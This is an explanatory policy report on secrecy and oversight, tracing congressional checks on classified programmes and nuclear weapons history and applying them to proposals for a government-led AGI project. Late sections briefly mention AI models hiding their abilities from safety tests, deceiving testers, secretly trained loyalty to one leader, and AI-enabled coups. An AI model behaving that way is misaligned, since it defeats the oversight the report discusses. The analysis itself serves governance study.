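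For *National Security* (1992), GAO obtained unclassified summaries of five of the 51 directives it knew had been issued by autumn 1990. Four of the five made policy, on subjects including Soviet immigration, space and the security of government telecommunications. Three of the committees that weren't regularly receiving copies told GAO that they learned of a directive only if officials happened to cite it by number.

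When the subcommittee asked for only the title, number and a summary of each directive, the council replied that it would advise the president to claim executive privilege. An earlier audit had counted at least 1,042 directives since 1961, and the public had seen 247 of them. About half of those 247 set policy, ordered officials to carry it out or committed government resources.

Directives don't usually have the force of law, and they can't override a statute, but they can determine what agencies do for years. NSPM-11, President Trump's 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, is one of these directives. Its main text is public, so Congress is better informed than it was in 1992, but legislators may have to ask for the classified annex.

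### Where oversight worked

Congress has stopped secret programmes. It ended covert aid to factions in Angola's civil war in 1976. A staff member told Zegart that in the five years before 2009, the Senate objected to three secret satellite programmes with support from both parties, and two of them were cancelled. In 2004 Rockefeller publicly criticised a satellite programme that the intelligence committee had twice voted to end but appropriators had continued to fund. Its cost had reportedly risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. Members could judge satellites more easily than surveillance law, because rising costs and the limits of a camera are easy to understand.

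Goldsmith, the lawyer who challenged the surveillance programme, defends the oversight system more broadly in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argues that critics focus too narrowly on Congress, and that after 2001 government lawyers, inspectors general, judges, journalists and human rights groups exposed secret policies and forced presidents to change them. In his view, this scrutiny also strengthened the presidency, because the policies that survived it became more legitimate, and President Obama kept many of them.

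The events of March 2004 are good evidence for Goldsmith's view. A few lawyers made a wartime president change a programme that the vice president had told them was saving thousands of lives. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled against the military commissions Bush had set up to try detainees. Congress also contributed to the network Goldsmith describes by passing a 2008 law that ordered the inspectors general to review the surveillance programme.

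But officials subject to oversight often controlled who could carry it out. Goldsmith learned of the surveillance programme only because Philbin persuaded Cheney's counsel to give him access. Ashcroft had unsuccessfully asked for his deputy and his chief of staff to be told. CIA officials gave their inspector general false information. Feinstein's 2014 *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* addressed the agency's search of computers that her committee's investigators used.

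The famous cases may also be unrepresentative, because they leave out the bad ideas that officials dropped for fear of a hearing and the abuses that no one exposed.

Even when these checks worked, they were slow. The public learned of the warrantless surveillance after four years, partly because *The New York Times* held the story for about a year at the government's request. The secret interpretation of Section 215 had been in use for seven years when Snowden leaked it. Companies replace frontier models within months, so a correction that took that long would come many model generations too late.

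## What does the history of nuclear weapons show about secret decisions?

The United States has made its nuclear decisions through classified channels since the 1940s, but Congress's role has varied widely. Congress paid for the first atomic bombs while almost none of its members knew what the money was for. By 1960, a congressional committee was inspecting nuclear weapons on bases across Europe and telling the military what was wrong with them.

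### Paying for the bomb

At first, officials paid for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, out of general military funds. By 1944 the project needed more money than they could easily hide, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers turned to the leaders of Congress, briefing three members of the House in February, including Speaker Sam Rayburn, and four senators in June. *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), a *New York Times* podcast episode, is about these seven lawmakers.

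Congressional leaders agreed to fund the Manhattan Project and keep its purpose secret. They hid the money in appropriations bills and told colleagues that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. In 1944, Congress authorised $800 million for the project without realising what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

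The seven could question Stimson and his advisers, but they couldn't hold a hearing or ask an outside physicist whether the answers made sense. Other members of Congress had even less information. In 1945 Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded the military, was angry that officials wouldn't give him any details. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, went to see Engel and two colleagues. In a memo to Stimson, Patterson (1945) wrote that he had told the congressmen it was the department's most secret and most important project, and that he did not know its nature himself. He also reproached Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer.

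Patterson may have said this to end the conversation. If it was true, one of the War Department's most senior civilians was vouching for a project he couldn't describe because of the scientists who backed it. Engel got to visit the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that May, but by then the government had spent most of the money.

Harry Truman was also told little. As a senator, he ran a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and Stimson persuaded him to drop his questions about the project. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but did not receive a proper briefing until he was president, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

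Secrecy helped hide the Manhattan Project from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In early 1945, Soviet intelligence knew far more about the weapon than the US vice president did.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of the US nuclear weapons programme and created a category of information called Restricted Data. Congress replaced the law in 1954, mainly to let private companies build reactors, but kept the category. Restricted Data covers information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, how to produce the material that fuels them, and how to generate energy from that material. Information stays in the category until officials remove it.

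Under the "born secret" rule, information about nuclear weapon design is secret as soon as it exists. Unlike in ordinary classification, no official has to decide that it is secret, and the government needn't have any claim to it. If a physicist works out a new weapon design at home from published papers, the design is automatically secret. Government lawyers used the phrase "classified at birth" in a brief quoted in the *New York Law Journal* by James Goodale, a lawyer who had represented *The New York Times*. They argued that the rule applied even to a writer's own original work.

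Restricted Data is also harder to challenge. The interagency panel that hears classification appeals can't overrule the Energy Department on atomic secrets, according to *Newly declassified documents from the Eisenhower and Johnson*, from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The Archive obtained a record of a White House discussion from the late 1950s, but the panel had no power to object when the department kept some of it blacked out.

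The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, after *The Progressive*, a political magazine, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The editor, Erwin Knoll, gave the magazine's reasons in a recording kept by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979). He suspected that there might be no real secrets left to protect, and that secrecy was "awfully convenient" for officials when people such as Congressman Ronald Dellums asked about nuclear weapons.

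On 27 February the magazine sent Morland's draft to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*. The department's director of classification was alarmed and concluded that the draft contained Restricted Data. Officials offered to rewrite the article without that data, but the magazine refused. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and explained his reasoning later that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). His ruling is one of the few in the United States to stop a story before publication, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

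Warren had to rule on physics that he couldn't judge himself. The affidavits excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* show that the experts disagreed about whether the article contained real secrets, and one government witness admitted to having no scientific training. Morland had no clearance and said he had used public sources and interviews. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that Knoll told officials he was "incredulous" that a writer with so little background could have found such an important secret.

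The ban lasted six months and nineteen days. The government dropped the case after others published much the same information, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

Warren saw no reason the public needed to know how to build a hydrogen bomb in order to debate nuclear policy. He was probably right, but the born secret rule doesn't separate dangerous technical details from facts that matter for policy. An equivalent law for AI could make a company's discovery about its own model secret before anyone had considered whether customers should know about it.

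### A committee inside the secret

The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Congress gave it stronger powers than the intelligence committees would later have. It could write legislation for both chambers, and it employed its own staff and scientific consultants with clearances. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and after 1954 the Defense Department did too. From 1958, agreements to share military nuclear technology with allies could not take effect for 60 days, and the two chambers could veto them jointly during that time. The Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983, so Congress couldn't simply copy that veto today.

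James Ramey, who directed the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, described the committee's access to information in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, written around 1960. The committee believed its right to information covered decisions that officials were still considering, but the Defense Department reported only on "significant" matters, and only after it had decided them. Ramey gives specific examples, although he had an interest in making the committee look diligent.

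In March 1959 Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, published a Defense Department report showing that fallout from weapons tests was coming down from the stratosphere much faster than the Atomic Energy Commission had predicted. The committee's staff had argued with the department until it agreed to declassify the report, and even then the department tried to keep the "confidential" label on it. A legislator without a clearance wouldn't have known the report existed, let alone asked for it.

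The committee had more trouble finding out how the United States was sharing its weapons. The law required Americans to keep custody of nuclear warheads, but the military had placed some on missiles that British crews operated. To launch, an American officer and a British officer each had to turn a key. Officials did not tell the committee about this "two-key" arrangement until it asked. Reporters later toured a British missile base and published photographs of the system while it was still officially secret. Ramey thought people in the executive branch were leaking information to build support for the arrangement while classification kept the committee's members from answering in public.

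In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Chet Holifield, who led the trip, described the findings at a secret session two years later, and the transcript is now public (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He said the United States had custody on paper, but for practical purposes the allies had the weapons. At one base, the only link to the American commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

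Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could open. The lock would protect a weapon if rebellious officers seized the base, a possibility Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". The committee took the idea to the AEC, whose laboratories began work immediately. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy issued a memorandum on installing the locks, called permissive action links, on weapons in Europe. By March 1963 the project had the highest national priority, according to the list of papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

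Holifield wasn't impartial about his own committee's success, and others had thought of locks too. Fred Iklé had recommended them in a 1958 study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, but his recommendation had not led to action. The committee's members had the clearances to get onto the bases, brought someone who understood warheads, and could report directly to the president. They noticed a problem that the people running the bases had come to accept.

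The committee's judgment was less impressive once the executive wanted to put locks on weapons that stayed entirely in American hands. The committee had worried about foreign governments and saboteurs, not American officers, and by 1962 it was opposing these additional locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with the committee because he feared that a nuclear explosion could destroy a headquarters and leave American troops with weapons they couldn't unlock. He also told the committee that its inspections had been helpful and that he liked to hear from responsible people outside the military.

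Holifield assured Lemnitzer that the committee had issued no press release about the locks and would keep the matter confidential. This discretion gave the committee access but left other legislators and the public to trust its account.

### Too close to the industry

Critics came to think that the committee deserved less trust on nuclear power. It was supposed to supervise the atomic programme, but its members also wanted the programme to grow, and several represented places that benefited. Anderson represented New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos, and Senator Henry Jackson represented Washington, where the Hanford site made plutonium. In 1958, after the committee pressed for more plutonium production, Congress authorised $145 million for a new reactor at Hanford.

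Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, another member, also sponsored the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. The argument for it was reasonable, since private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk and companies wouldn't build reactors without protection. But the same small group of legislators was encouraging companies to build reactors, limiting their liability, and overseeing the agency that judged whether the reactors were safe.

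By the 1970s, scientists and environmental groups were challenging the AEC's safety standards and found the Joint Committee more inclined to defend the programme than to investigate their complaints. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among several committees.

Although much of the controversy was about power stations and many of the facts were public, secrecy made the committee's loyalties more important. Legislators could ask farmers or economists for a second opinion on farm policy, but on warheads they could consult only people the committee or the executive had already chosen. The committee's consultants also came from the nuclear weapons establishment they were helping to inspect. Agnew, for example, had spent most of his career at Los Alamos and later ran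 it.

### War plans that civilians couldn't read

The military's plans for nuclear war were harder to see than the weapons, even for civilians in the executive branch. In 1960 planners at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the air force's long-range bombers and missiles, prepared the first plan that combined the targets of all the services. President Dwight Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to the command's headquarters to examine the plan. Kistiakowsky reported that it assigned far more explosive power to many targets than needed to destroy them. Eisenhower told an aide that the findings had frightened him.

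Eisenhower was a former general and had asked for the plan himself, yet he had to send a scientist with a presidential order to find out what was in it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at RAND before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled that the Joint Chiefs told their staff not to mention their main war plan to the defense secretary's civilian staff. He published the full account decades later, when he was a fierce critic of nuclear policy.

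The problem lasted well beyond the 1960s. Presidents wrote general guidance, and officers in Nebraska turned it into lists of targets that few civilians saw. In the late 1980s, Pentagon civilians led by Franklin Miller got a detailed look at those lists. They found that planners had aimed many more warheads at some targets than the guidance called for, and their review helped reduce the number of weapons in the plan. Until then, civilian leaders had no way to check whether the military was following the policy they approved.

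### Advance permission to fire

Presidents also secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without a further order. The National Security Council's 1956 *Basic National Security Policy* left the president to decide whether to give such permission in advance. Later that year, Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions that allowed the commanders of the Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic to use nuclear weapons if an emergency left no time for the president or a successor to decide.

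Eisenhower had a good reason to delegate authority to use nuclear weapons in advance. Otherwise, if a Soviet attack on Washington killed the president, the United States might have been unable to respond, and that possibility might have tempted the Soviet Union to strike first. But he was uneasy about delegating, and insisted that the authority not pass further down, for instance to the commander of an army in Europe, without the president's specific approval.

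Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that, under existing instructions, a commander who couldn't reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Three months later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. In March 1964 he still recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, which was "basically the same".

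Historians had worked out that presidents had given commanders some form of advance authority to use nuclear weapons, but they had almost no documents until 1998, when the National Security Archive released the papers described in its *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Large parts are still missing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which contains the Strategic Air Command's instructions, has a section headed "Operational Limitations". Officials have withheld everything under that heading, so readers can see that the commander's authority had limits but not what they were.

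Neither Congress nor the public could debate this arrangement while it mattered most. Secrecy about the exact conditions was defensible, because an enemy could have tried to exploit them. Keeping the policy's existence secret is harder to defend. The instructions were supposed to deter an attack on Washington, and they couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about them.

### One person's decision

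The US president alone can order a deliberate nuclear strike. In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing on that power by a foreign affairs committee of either chamber since 1976. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and Senator Ben Cardin said constituents were asking about nuclear orders at public meetings. The transcript is in the committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

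The main argument for the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves no time to assemble Congress. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, contrasted that emergency with a case in which the president wakes the military and demands a strike. The president would then need many people to cooperate, and they would ask why.

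Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded U.S. nuclear forces, first warned senators that secrecy limited what he could tell them. He said that officers must refuse an illegal order, and that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have told the president he wasn't ready to proceed. Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next. "I do not know exactly," Kehler replied. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, thought the president could tell the defense secretary to order the commander to comply, and could replace either of them for refusing.

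All three witnesses advised Congress to be careful about changing the launch authority system, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. Feaver said that commanders must always be able to use nuclear weapons on a valid order and must never use them without one, and that strengthening one of these guarantees can weaken the other. He also credited members of Congress with pushing for the locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

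Bob Corker, the committee's chairman, opened the hearing by saying that no general or admiral has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The same statement would have been false in 1962, and hardly anyone in Congress could have corrected it. The public still doesn't know whether any president since Johnson has ended the advance permissions.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a law barring a president from launching a nuclear first strike without Congress's approval. They first introduced it under President Obama, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey to President Biden. The latest version is the U.S. Congress' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). The House sent its bill to two committees in January 2025, the last action listed in WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). Another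 bill, described in the Office of Representative Scott Peters' *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025), would also give Congress a role in the decision.

The war with Iran revived the argument in 2026. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that the president's psychology increased the risk of unwise nuclear use. In September, the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby told senators in a closed hearing that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published the testimony and wrote that no legislator had mentioned the disclosure in public.

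### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with AI is weakest on physical control. Under the 1946 act, the government owned the country's fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need, and officials could count and guard it. Someone who had read Morland's article still couldn't build a bomb without that material. An AI model is a set of files, so a thief who copies its weights needs only enough computing power to run it, and developers of open models let anyone download them.

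AI is also a commercial product with a vast number of users. Almost nobody outside the government could have used a warhead design, so the public lost little when it was kept secret. But hospitals, banks and software companies could use a restricted AI model to repair their own systems. Outside researchers can also test a model once it is on sale, which they couldn't do with a hydrogen bomb, so secrecy about AI shuts out many more people who could find a mistake.

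Nuclear secrets also last longer than AI secrets. A bomb design from the 1950s would still be dangerous today. Competitors may match a frontier model's abilities within months, after which the government has much less reason to hide what that model could do. Officials kept the instructions to nuclear commanders secret for nearly 40 years, and it would be hard to justify keeping an AI policy secret for that long.

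An inspection like Holifield's would also be more complicated for AI. His group could look at a missile and see who was guarding it. Inspectors would have to examine test results, access records and the model itself at several competing companies, and the model might have changed by their next visit.

The nuclear history is more useful for showing who understands a secret decision and can check it. Few people understand frontier models, have clearances and need to know about a particular test, and the same was true of warheads. A legislator who hears that a model has passed the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 is in much the same position as Judge Warren, who had to choose between experts on a subject he didn't know. The president could also have trouble, because officials might apply the threshold more strictly or more loosely than the White House intended, as military planners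 did with nuclear guidance. Only someone who saw the individual results would notice.

Feaver's distinction is useful for decisions about AI, which can be rushed, though rarely as rushed as a response to a missile attack. If criminals were already using a model to shut down power stations, officials might have to act within hours and explain themselves later. Decisions about whether to release a model are usually slower. The government's review can last up to 30 days, which is long enough to brief a committee and let its own experts look at the results.

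## What would a government-led AI project change?

Under Executive Order 14409, officials review frontier models that companies have already built. In a government-led AI project, officials would decide what to build, who could work on it and when to train the next model, and they might never release the result. Outsiders learn the most about a model once they can use it, so they would know much less about one that stayed inside the project.

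Advocates of a government-led AI project usually want it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

### What advocates have proposed

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development between late 2026 and 2028. He imagined a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than a military seizure of the labs. The labs would join more or less "voluntarily". A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

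Aschenbrenner thinks that private companies can't stop China from stealing their models and that competition would push them to neglect safety. He also thinks that no chief executive should command what could become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months to investigate ambiguous safety results, just after hearing that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

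Aschenbrenner doesn't specify who would make that decision, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances would look like. He wants Congress involved because it would have to fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Senators could question the person in charge at a confirmation hearing, but they wouldn't learn from it about a training decision made two years later.

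The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first recommendation of its November 2024 report. It asked Congress to fund it and let the executive sign broad multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies. The commission also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating". Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that this rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold and anything else the project needed, though it wouldn't let the government seize a company's property.

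The commission's recommendation covers money and supplies but doesn't specify who would run the project, what they would have to tell Congress or what they could keep secret. Multiyear contracts would help companies plan expensive data centres but give legislators fewer chances to attach conditions to the money. Two months after the recommendation, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, also urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

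*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed of these proposals. The consultancy Gladstone AI published it after a year of research and more than 100 interviews. Input from officials in dozens of departments and agencies led Harris and Harris to conclude that the Energy Department would probably have to own the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run frontier research day to day, so Harris and Harris suggest a partnership in which labs do much of the technical work and officials supervise security, the control of the AI and the chain of command.

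Harris and Harris worry about that chain of command more than Aschenbrenner does. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place before they are needed, and cite nuclear weapons as an example of balancing speed, security and democratic accountability. Project designers would have to decide how many people must independently approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power had compromised.

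Harris and Harris note that authority to launch nuclear weapons doesn't always begin with the president, and suggest that a superintelligence project could also let a few people make narrow, urgent decisions. Presidents did delegate nuclear authority this way, but they hid the arrangement from the public for decades, which makes the precedent less reassuring. A nuclear commander also has few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to fire, while someone with access to a very capable AI model could ask it for almost anything. Harris and Harris suggest that no one should be allowed to use a highly persuasive model alone.

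Harris and Harris believe the government couldn't hide the project's existence, because its data centre would use so much electricity. Splitting the data centre between distant sites wouldn't help, since intelligence specialists told them that the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. The secrecy would cover what the project was doing. They expect a small group to closely guard the information behind major decisions, to prevent leaks. Their own public report has passages blacked out, including part of its description of what the project's AI should be able to do to adversaries.

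### What the Genesis Mission does

The US government already has an AI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The Energy Department runs the programme, which gives scientists computing power and government data to train specialised scientific models and automate experiments. It aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

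The order does not direct the department to build AGI. The Energy Department says the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by October 2026. In one, Brookhaven National Laboratory leads work on simulating up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day. The department has also put Lux, its first supercomputer for the mission, into service at Oak Ridge. It now calls AI "Super Intelligence", which makes the programme sound closer to Aschenbrenner's project than it is.

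The mission's funding also suggests a different kind of programme. Its main funding competition offered $293 million, about a thousandth of the $300 billion that Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The mission depends heavily on those companies and their suppliers. In October 2026, eleven partners promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

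The order requires the shared computing platform to follow "applicable classification" rules, but it doesn't make the mission secret. Under those rules, a project that uses weapons data would be classified, while one on crop disease normally wouldn't be. The department must also vet users and make outside partners follow the rules on classified information and exports. The department publishes its list of scientific challenges, and researchers compete openly for grants.

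Control of the Genesis Mission is more concentrated than its research. The energy secretary runs the programme under the general leadership of the president's science adviser, and ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* says that political appointees decide on the platform and research goals. The secretary must report every year to the president on what the platform can do and what its partnerships have achieved, but the order requires no report to Congress. Legislators can still ask about spending, and they have reason to because, according to Zhang, the under secretary who leads the mission, Darío Gil, has had to dispute reports that his office diverted other research money to it.

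| Proposal or programme | Who decides | Who knows | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | A government chain of command, with the labs as partners | Congress knows that the project exists and pays for it; the Senate might confirm its leaders | The models, the research methods and most work at the secure site |
| The US-China commission's programme | The executive | Not specified | Not specified |
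| Gladstone AI's project | Probably the Energy Department, with labs doing much of the research | Project leaders and an oversight team that talks directly to researchers | Information behind major decisions, and plans against adversaries |
| Genesis Mission | The energy secretary and the president's science adviser | The president receives annual reports; the public sees the challenges and many of the projects | Whatever existing rules already classify |

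A president could use the Genesis Mission as a starting point for something more ambitious. It already has a platform meant for large-scale model training, national laboratories that are used to handling secrets, and agreements with the leading AI companies. NSPM-11 also assigned it work. But under the executive order that created the mission, much of it is subject to available appropriations, so a president who wanted to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single frontier model would almost certainly need Congress to fund it.

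### How one project concentrates power

Suppose the leaders of a government project decide that a new model is safe enough to manage the military's network defences, but a researcher thinks the safety tests were too easy. If several companies were building similar models, the researcher could resign and join a competitor. Another lab might find the same weakness in its own model and publish it, or customers might notice something wrong.

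In a single classified project, the researcher couldn't describe the tests to anyone without a clearance and a need to know. No other American lab would be working at the same level, so nobody else could run a comparable test, and resigning might mean leaving the field. The people who had approved the model would also control the main way to complain about it. Foreign developers' models would still provide some evidence, but if the project were far ahead, no rival's products would show what its models could do.

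The number of people inside the project could shrink too. Harris and Harris expect AI systems to take over much of the research, which could leave a few people, or even one, in control of a lab's most advanced work.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, explains why this matters beyond safety testing. Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that obeyed only one leader could replace some of those people. The head of a lab could also secretly train models to remain loyal to him or her when other people used them. The group that controlled the best models would have an unmatched advantage in planning, propaganda and hacking.

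A plotter wouldn't need to replace the whole army. *AI-enabled coups* notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions stopped other forces from intervening. The risk is greatest if one project has much more powerful AI than anyone else.

This directly challenges Aschenbrenner, who trusts the government with superintelligence partly because its checks have lasted for centuries. One of the checks he mentions is that generals can refuse illegal orders, which works only while leaders need the generals.

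Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became extremely fast, the first project to build AGI might gain a large enough lead to decide what happened to the rest of the world. The project could hand its models to elected leaders or publish them, but nobody could force it to. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative and depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress is. If rivals were only a few months behind and caught up, the project would have much less freedom to ignore them.

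Private companies could concentrate power in the same way. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether merging Western efforts would be good or bad, but its best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of the risk of concentrated power. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

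An international project might spread control more widely. Researchers at Forethought have compared projects led by the United Nations, one government, private companies and a coalition of countries. One of their models is Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A project like Intelsat would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon, and its members would have voting rights.

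Allied governments could then block a decision that a US president wanted to make alone. But international control doesn't necessarily involve legislatures. Aschenbrenner's model for cooperation between democracies is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt promised not to use nuclear weapons against other countries without each other's consent. Two leaders could check each other under such a pact without telling their voters.

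### A board that could stop a training run

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a government-led AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Her main proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The board would approve or reject each training run that used more computing power than previous ones, and important uses of a new model inside the project.

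The project would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before initial training, after it, before staff used the model in their work, and before anyone gave it wider access to data or computers. At each one, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers may not be able to make a convincing case for very advanced models yet, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

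She compares the AGI board with two existing nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. It can inspect the Energy Department's weapons facilities, but the department can reject its advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations, can make binding decisions. The AGI board would have expert members, as the safety board does, and the power to make binding decisions, as the commission does.

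Other safeguards would help bad news reach the board:

- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run for a short time. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision.
- Staff could raise a formal objection through a representative, to stay anonymous. A panel from outside their chain of command would have to try to resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
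- A special inspector general with technical expertise could examine the project, while a separate team estimated the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. Existing law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer who thinks a model might be deceiving its testers may not be able to prove the danger is specific. She discusses a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

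### What if the president wants to go ahead?

Suppose the board has five members and needs four votes to approve a training run. Three vote in favour, but the other two refuse because the technical team can't show that its tests would catch a model hiding its abilities. The president has just received intelligence that China is a few weeks behind, and wants to start anyway.

The president could try to replace the two members. Senate confirmation would slow the appointment of new ones, but if the law counted only the votes of serving members, firing both would turn three votes out of five into three out of three. President Trump fired a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the models for the board, in June 2025. Congress could require four votes regardless of how many seats were empty, and try to limit the president's power to remove members. The four-vote rule would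 be useful even if a court rejected the limits on removal.

Officials could also avoid the vote by describing the new run as an experiment below the board's threshold, or by dividing it into stages that each looked minor. Board members would need their own access to the computers and staff to notice this. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving them as much access as on-site contractors have, which is better than relying on briefings from the project's leaders.

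The president could also ignore the board, claiming that Congress can't restrict the commander in chief during an emergency. Government lawyers made a similar claim to justify warrantless surveillance after 2001. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting the president stop a training run by giving the order to a designated person on site, but a president could also pressure that person to start one.

The two dissenting members might then be unable to tell the public what had happened, because the vote and the evidence would be classified. An affected company can sometimes sue over an export order, but probably no one outside the project would know enough to sue over a secret training run. Congress could cut off funding if someone told it in time and it hadn't already committed the money for several years.

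The board would still make it harder to proceed quietly. A formal vote against a training run would give the project's staff a reason to refuse, as the Justice Department's objections to warrantless surveillance gave senior officials in 2004. Harris and Harris ask whether the project should use codes and keys. A technical lock that required both the board's key and the president's would be harder to override than a written rule, though its engineers would need to make sure nobody at the site could bypass it.

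The board also wouldn't prevent every misuse of power. Hastings-Woodhouse limits its role to technical safety as far as possible and leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her paper. A president could therefore ask for a model that passed every safety test and then use it to spy on political opponents. Forethought's report on coups addresses some of these misuses. Its proposals include auditing models for hidden loyalties, spreading decisions among more people, giving other institutions access to capable AI, and writing rules for legitimate military and cyber uses.

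### The case against a government project

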